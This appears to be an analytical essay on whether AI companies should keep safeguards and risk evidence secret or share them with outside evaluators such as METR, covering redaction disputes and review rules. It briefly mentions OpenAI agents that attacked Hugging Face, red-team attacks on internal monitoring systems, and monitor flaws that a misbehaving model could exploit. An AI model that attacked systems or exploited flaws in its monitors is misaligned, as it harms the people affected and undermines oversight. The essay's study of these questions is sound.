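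RAND recommends both secrecy towards the public and scrutiny by outsiders. At SL2, a company should have an independent review and reward people who report flaws. At SL3, it should give an elite external team access to its design, code and employee credentials. If the team still cannot break in, the company has some evidence that its security does not depend on obscurity. The company can get this evidence without publishing the design, which is one reason to give evaluators more access than the public.

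### Why AI safeguards may be harder to fix

The main reply to the computer security argument is that AI flaws are harder to repair. Hall and colleagues report Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may therefore be a better comparison for AI than cybersecurity. A programmer can often correct a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but a model's behaviour comes from training, so there may be no equivalent line to change.

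AI safeguards also lack the guarantees of cryptography. A cryptographer can state precisely what a cipher protects against and under which assumptions. Defining every dangerous request that a filter should catch is much harder, and proving that the filter catches them all is harder still. RAND considers AI-specific defences less reliable than most of its other measures. Thiergart and colleagues describe reliably detecting malicious content as an unsolved research problem.

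Publicity may therefore weaken such defences more. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that knowing how a detection system works can help an attacker avoid it. Some people also worry that future models could learn published test details from their training data, which would make the tests less informative.

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to decide when publication helps defenders more than attackers. Publication does less harm if attackers would have found the information anyway or cannot use it. It does more good if defenders did not already know about the problem, an effective fix exists, and the fix is easy to distribute. Software flaws often meet these conditions, since developers can usually write a patch within weeks and distribute it online.

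Other flaws are hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, which meant changing locks around the world. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. But they were writing about research that people could misuse, such as text generators, not about descriptions of safeguards. Much of their argument concerns social habits that are hard to fix. For example, criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, exploiting people's trust in voices they recognise.

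Finding a fix for a flawed safeguard may be hard, but a company that runs the model on its own servers can apply the fix for all users at once. If someone has stolen the weights, though, no later improvement will reach the stolen copy. Publishing a flaw in weight security before it is fixed is therefore more dangerous than publishing a flaw in a filter that the company can quickly replace.

The effect of secrecy also depends on the attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it themselves. An amateur could do little with a description of a company's network, while a leading intelligence agency might obtain one through an insider. Secrecy probably makes the most difference against attackers between these extremes. It may still slow down an intelligence agency, which is consistent with RAND's advice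 to use secrecy alongside other protections at SL4.

### An example with invented numbers

Secrecy can make a safeguard safer or less safe, depending on how easy the safeguard is to repair. Suppose a safeguard has one serious flaw. The risk is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, multiplied by the chance that the company has not fixed it first. The calculation below uses invented numbers.

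| Situation | Attacker finds the flaw | Not fixed first | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details secret | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Details published, flaw easy to fix | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Details published, flaw hard to fix | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

In both cases, publication makes the attacker more likely to find the flaw. It still reduces the total risk when the flaw is easy to fix, because outside help makes a timely repair much more likely. When the flaw is hard to fix, publication more than doubles the risk. With these numbers, publication is safer than secrecy only if it lowers the chance that the flaw stays unfixed to below 0.28.

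A hard-to-fix flaw might also be less likely to be repaired under secrecy. But even if the company never repaired it, the risk under secrecy would be 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, still lower than 0.30.

The calculation assumes that a company publishes all the details or none, but a company can choose which ones to publish. Naming the type of safeguard would probably raise the attacker's chances much less than publishing its thresholds. The example also leaves out how much damage an attack would do and any benefit of publication other than faster repair.

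Private disclosure could do better than either option. If outside experts could get the same repairs made without alerting attackers, the risk would fall to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the easy flaw and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the hard one. These figures assume that a small group of experts would find solutions as well as the wider public, and that the company would act on what they found. The history of anonymised data gives some reason to doubt the second assumption, since many organisations changed their practices only after researchers demonstrated the attacks publicly.

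## What readers lose, and whether outside reviewers can make up for it

A company that shows its defences to a few outside experts may get flaws fixed without alerting attackers, but everyone else still has to take its safety claims on trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on one of METR's investigations, describes what they lose. Her essay is about the risk that people lose control of AI systems, not about weapons or theft.

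Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of outsiders "verifying" safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She would rather have outside investigators look for new evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

Cotra expects publication to help companies learn from each other. Competitors could in theory share details privately instead, but this is legally and socially hard, and she says people have tried it and found it very difficult. So companies study each other's papers and risk reports, which rarely explain a method well enough to copy it.

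Publication would also let outside scientists help set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like anyone else, but they gain much less from faster progress than company employees do. Cotra expects standards written with their help to balance safety and speed differently.

She also argues that if evaluators investigate a company and publish only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they did a good job. When they publish their evidence and methods too, other scientists can judge their work, and it is harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

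Cotra accepts that investigators have little time and that companies will insist on redactions to protect intellectual property. METR's report on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Cotra also accepts that readers have to trust evaluators not to lie, but does not want them to have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions.

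Most of the evidence she has in mind would do little to help someone plan an attack. An account of how a company trains a model to behave well, for example, does not help anyone make a virus. Flaws in the systems that monitor a company's own AI agents are an exception, because an insider or a misbehaving model could exploit them.

### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic's alternative to full publication is to let outside organisations read the unpublished material and publish their conclusions. Section 3.6 of its policy sets out how this should work for risk reports. The company calls the practice an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

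A review is mandatory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Models cross that threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

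A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk, so that someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess" whether they agree with Anthropic. The chief executive, the board, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, can decide whether a report is significantly redacted. The trust can also request a review at any time, though the review may be private.

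Under these conditions, Anthropic could heavily redact a chapter on biological weapons without triggering a mandatory review, as long as it had not concluded that its models could automate AI research. Yet biological weapons are where the information-hazard argument is strongest. The company also decides for itself whether its redactions are heavy and whether its models have that capability. The main internal check is that employees who see the unredacted report can object.

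The rules are stricter once a review begins. Reviewers must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in Anthropic, and reasons to be candid, and the trust must approve them. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It may withhold material from them only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not just because the material is sensitive.

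The reviewers assess the evidence and reasoning, and then four aspects of the redactions:

- what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much
- whether they agree with its public reasons
- whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
- whether any redaction matters to their disagreements with the report.

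The last item is especially useful to the public, because a reviewer can say whether a marked gap affects the conclusion. Reviewers may not reveal confidential information, including a model's architecture, cost or size, but Anthropic says it will not otherwise restrict what they publish.

### How much evaluators need to see

"Access" can mean anything from receiving a short written assurance to searching a company's files freely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the information a company might give evaluators into three levels. The table shows how the levels apply to a company's own test results and to its safeguards.

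| Level of disclosure | Company's own tests | Safeguards | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Brief statements about the results | A list of safeguards, known weaknesses and types of incident tracked | Evaluators can check very little |
| Substantial | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Filter thresholds, designs and performance figures | A leak could show attackers where the filters are weak |
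| Comprehensive | Full reports and transcripts of attempts to misuse the model | Direct access to filters, and the data used to train refusals | A leak could expose details about pathogens or prompts that defeat the safeguards |

OpenAI once made a minimal disclosure to METR, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That gave METR some reassurance but no way to find an error in OpenAI's tests. With full transcripts, evaluators can see whether a model did badly because it lacked an ability or because the company tested it poorly.

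Wider access also creates security risks. A malicious evaluator could misuse a model that has no safeguards, and an honest one who works with several companies could carry one company's secrets to another. Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

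Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, reading rooms on company premises, logs of who opened which file, and accounts that expire. They have not tested how well these measures work for AI. Still, sharing information with a few evaluators under these controls is much less certain to expose it than publishing it. A company that cites public safety to refuse even this access would need to explain why the controls are not enough.

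Outside evaluators also need enough time to use their access. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, whereas under the EU's Code of Practice at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the more obvious problems.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026

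METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what reviewers can do, and some of it directly supports the security argument. In March 2026 a METR employee finished three weeks of attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, a research nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Neither company had to publish the full workings of its monitoring to get this help.

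Reviewing a risk report is different, because readers want to know whether the company's conclusion is right. In March, METR published its first such review of the year, on the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text. METR described the redactions and Anthropic's argument, and found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

Confidential access did not stop METR from publishing a much more critical review in May. It examined a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI could speed up AI research, and METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the results were weak evidence of the overall risk because of the survey's sample size and wording, and because earlier research had shown that people answer such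 questions unreliably.

But the same review exposed a weakness in the rules. The February section had no specific redactions for METR to judge, yet it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A company that summarises its evidence instead of blacking it out may therefore avoid reviewers' questions about redactions, although reviewers can still object that the report contains too little information.

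METR's most thorough study, published in November, was about the same danger. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the study was done. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

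METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, though other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

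With so much uncertainty, readers would want to see the other evidence, but Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers must therefore trust METR on the kind of difficult judgement that Cotra wants them to be able to make themselves.

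METR could at least show where the gaps were. It had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

### The reason for the November redactions

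Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, has since written to Anthropic to ask about these redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White said the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers.

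The letter does not mention attackers, weapons, or theft of model weights, so its stated reason is commercial, and the security argument for confidentiality does not cover it. Anthropic may have good reasons for not helping its rivals move faster, but they would also have to outweigh the loss of evidence about a serious risk.

White also refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Anthropic said it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, so it does not seem to have used the redactions to suppress findings it disliked.

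The redactions also conflict with the first benefit Cotra hopes for, which is that companies will learn from each other's published work. Anthropic removed this material partly so that other developers could not use it. The two aims are compatible if companies can separate safety methods from techniques that make models more capable, but this may be hard to do with evidence about how fast AI is improving AI.

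### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Even a redacted report can tell outsiders a lot. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the company's 186-page August risk report, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic for voluntarily revealing much new and sometimes alarming information, provided it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

The public and private versions gave different impressions on one important question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said that it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator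 implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the line and how unsure the company was. That line, a doubled rate of progress, is part of Anthropic's test for a highly capable model. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the highly capable threshold, and the report is significantly redacted, an external review becomes mandatory. Whether Anthropic must let reviewers in can therefore depend on its own interpretation of an uncertain estimate.

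METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers with only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect this. The review gave the public information that Anthropic's promise to mark redactions could not, because a mark does not show that the missing text expresses less confidence than the text around it.

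An attacker would gain nothing from learning that the estimate was close to two, so the security argument does not justify Anthropic's firmer public wording.

### The dispute over publication rights

Reviewers can correct a company's account only if the company lets them publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

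The companies worried about their trade secrets, especially that evaluators working inside their offices might later take what they had learned to a rival. Proposed remedies included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working inside two companies at once.

A person who knew about earlier dealings with the companies told Reuters that the information the companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. This leads to arguments and redactions. Experts also worried about the evaluators' independence, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Some said evaluators would be at the companies' mercy without agreed standards or laws.

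Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

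METR and Redwood's August report on the Hugging Face attack shows how OpenAI's approach works in practice. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand logs of what its agents had done, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators said they had identified any other omissions relevant to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after the company commented on it. Readers can take identified omissions into account, but they cannot see how the company's comments changed the emphasis.

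Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six of them received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

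A developer's right to redact an outside review can matter more than its lack of a veto. For METR's November assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence for them.

Stan also reports that, as of October, OpenAI planned to let outside groups test models during training. Findings that early would raise the question of when to publish, as well as what to redact. If a company could make evaluators delay publication, it might have time to fix a security flaw before attackers learned of it, as in coordinated disclosure. There would be less reason to delay a judgement about overall risk, because an attacker cannot exploit it and the public may need it before the company releases its next model.
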